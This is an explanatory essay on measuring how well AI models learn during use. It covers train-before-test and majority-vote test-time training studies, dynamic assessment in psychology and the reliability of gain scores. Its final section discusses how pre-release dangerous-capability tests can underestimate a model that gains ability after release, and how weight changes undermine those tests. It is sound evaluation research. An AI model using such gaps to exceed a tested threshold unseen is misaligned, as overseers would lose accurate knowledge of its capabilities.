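| Model | Year | Battery score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 3 |
| D | 2024 | 50 | 4 |
| E | 2025 | 60 | 5 |
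| F | 2026 | 76 | 9 |
| G | 2026 | 78 | 8 |
| H | 2026 | 80 | 7 |

The correlation between battery score and gain is 0.97, or 0.90 if calculated from ranks, but it comes almost entirely from the difference between old and new models. Among the top three models, the order by gain is the reverse of the order by battery score. An employer choosing among those three in 2026 by battery score would pick H, the slowest learner of the three.

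Epoch AI warns that, in its own correlations, benchmarks that cover a long period tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period for rankings to differ between benchmarks. Long-context and agent scores likewise correlated at only 0.46 across the ten models that Li and colleagues compared.

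General capability and learning seem to have risen together across recent model generations. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores, and *EdgeBench* found newer models improving faster from similar starting scores. So a general index may be a reasonable guide to whether next year's models will learn better than this year's, but the available evidence doesn't show that it can rank this year's leading models by how well they learn.

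### The same training for every model

A battery's scores can be misleading even when learning across tasks is not at issue, because some models have had more practice with the type of question it contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task". It does not require seeing the actual questions. They proposed giving every model the same relevant training before the test. After this adjustment, many abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models no longer appeared suddenly.

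Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, with up to 50,000 examples per benchmark. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

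τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its average across pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 before the training and 0.76 after. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The first principal component's share of the variation in scores also rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, meaning how well a model can perform after the same preparation as other models.

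Much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmarks therefore seems to come from some models being better prepared for a test than others. This is a reason not to use an ordinary score to predict how good a model will become. In one question-answering ranking, Qwen2-7B moved from 40th to 10th after every model received the same training.

But the results also suggest that a model's potential is easy to predict with the right measure. Ranking models without instruction tuning by how well they predicted recent ordinary text before the training gave almost the same order as ranking them by benchmark scores after it, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Most people use tuned models, so this measure would be less useful to them.

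Potential in this sense is still a final score, not a gain. A model that started well could have high potential even if it learned little from the training. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, which makes high agreement likely, much as a wide range of release dates does. The increase in agreement is more convincing because the same models were tested before and after.

The training also differs from most learning during use. Researchers chose up to 50,000 examples and changed the models' weights, while an agent at work may have to learn from ten customers and a few error messages. A model that is easy to train this way may not be good at learning during use.

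### One answered question and a majority vote

Many benchmarks don't come with training examples. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) develop a method that needs just one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question, mainly to familiarise it with the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's other questions 32 times, and the training rewards answers that match the most common one for that question. The model never sees the correct answers to these questions.

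The correlation between models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 before this training to 0.91 afterwards. Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. These versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared once every model had the same preparation. However, one version trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage.

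The method could in theory teach a model the test itself. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of one benchmark's questions and tested them on both halves. The two scores were very close.

Most of the improvement probably comes from bringing out existing skill. A small Llama model scored 0.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems before the training and 40.5% after it. The model is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from one answered question and its own majority votes. It may not have known how to present an answer before the training. Different test conditions could also explain part of the change, because the 0.6% score came from another paper.

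The medical results show that the first, answered question is useful and that the method can fail without it. On a test of diagnosing hospital patients from their records, Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. But when Wang and Heckel skipped the answered question for a small Qwen model, the model learned to give consistent answers by diagnosing appendicitis 99.93% of the time.

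Wang and Heckel's method therefore makes ordinary scores fairer, but the scores still don't measure learning, because the improvement mixes at least two effects: the model learns something new, and it becomes able to show what it already knew. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, and they have not yet tried the method on agents that must ask for information as they go.

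### Teaching during the test

Psychologists have argued about a similar question for almost a century. An ordinary intelligence test is a static assessment, in which the examiner records what the person can do without help. In a dynamic assessment, the examiner also teaches or gives hints and observes how much the person improves.

The idea owes much to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He described two children who solved problems at the level of an average eight-year-old when working alone, so an ordinary test would have given them the same score. With some help, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could go no further than those for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the difference between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development.

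Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, turned a similar idea into a practical method. He worked with immigrant children whose low scores on standard tests could reflect disrupted schooling or unfamiliarity with such tests. Examiners using his Learning Potential Assessment Device tested a child, taught the skills the problems required, and tested again. The help varied from child to child, which could bring out more of a child's ability but made scores harder to compare.

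Robert Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and colleagues used a more standardised version with schoolchildren in Tanzania. The children took reasoning tests, had a few minutes of instruction for each, and took the tests again. Their scores before and after instruction correlated at only about 0.3, and the later scores better predicted the children's results on other tests of thinking.

This doesn't show that the improvement itself predicted anything, because the second score, like a model's score after training, includes both the starting level and the gain. The lesson may have helped mainly by making an unfamiliar kind of test familiar, as Wang and Heckel's single question seems to do for models.

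The wider evidence on whether learning scores add anything to ordinary ones is mixed. In a 1998 review, Grigorenko and Sternberg found dynamic assessment promising but thought it had not yet shown clear enough advantages over ordinary tests to justify the extra resources it required. In 2008, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of how well it predicted later achievement. In some, adding it to ordinary tests improved the predictions. It predicted best when all students got the same help regardless of their answers, and when the students had disabilities.

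One reason for the mixed record may be that gains are hard to measure reliably. Suppose two tests have the same spread of scores and the same reliability R, meaning the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If the correlation between the tests is r, the reliability of the difference between them is

reliability of the gain = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If scores before and after learning have equal variance, a reliability of 0.9 each, and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gain score is only 0.5, so half the variation in measured gains would be random error. Such a noisy gain score could fail to predict later achievement even if learning ability matters a lot.

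Testers of AI models can reduce this error by repeating both conditions many times. The Tanzanian results are a reason to try tests that include teaching, but such tests have a mixed record in people, so testers shouldn't assume that the gain from teaching will predict usefulness at work better than an ordinary score does. To find out, they would have to compare both measures with how well the models later perform in real jobs.

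### Safety tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon, and compare its score with a threshold. If the model can learn in use, any ability it gains after release also matters. A model that scores 10 points below the threshold stays below it only if it can't gain 10 points from experience, and the ordinary score doesn't measure how much it could gain. A general index might provide a rough estimate, but the example of the eight models shows that a good predictor across generations can still be wrong about a particular new model.

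Familiarity causes a similar problem even if the model learns nothing new. A safety test that recorded the Llama model's 0.6% would have badly underestimated what a user could get from it after a little training.

One reply is that testers could include practice in the test. Epoch AI already does this in EBR-bench, where agents can practise before the playthroughs that count. A safety tester could likewise let a system practise in a closed environment, with its notes and tools, and then measure how close it comes to the threshold. The result would include the gain from practice, so the tester wouldn't have to infer that gain from a battery of tests.

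The practice would have to be long enough, because a system may stay in use for months. Some evidence suggests that testers could extrapolate from shorter runs. The curve in *EdgeBench* continued to fit average scores closely over 72 hours, although the researchers checked this on only 18 tasks and two models. But progress on single tasks often came in sudden jumps, and a safety tester is usually worried about a few specific tasks rather than the average. In EBR-bench, 18 playthroughs helped only slightly more than ten, which may mean that short practice is enough for current models. Assuming the same of future models or other tasks would be risky.

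The practice during the test would also have to resemble what happens after release. A company may give an agent private records and internal tools that no tester has seen, and what the agent learns from them could matter more than anything it learned in the test.

A developer's options for dealing with the remaining risk depend on where the system stores what it learns. If the weights stay frozen, an operator can read the system's notes, delete them, and return the system to the state that the testers examined. The reset that hides learning in a benchmark would then serve as a safety measure, though it would also erase any useful experience.

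If the weights change, nobody can easily read what the system has learned, and the original test results apply to a version that is no longer in use. The developer could keep a copy of the tested version and restore it if needed, or repeat the tests after each major update. Neither would work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't make users undo changes or report them.
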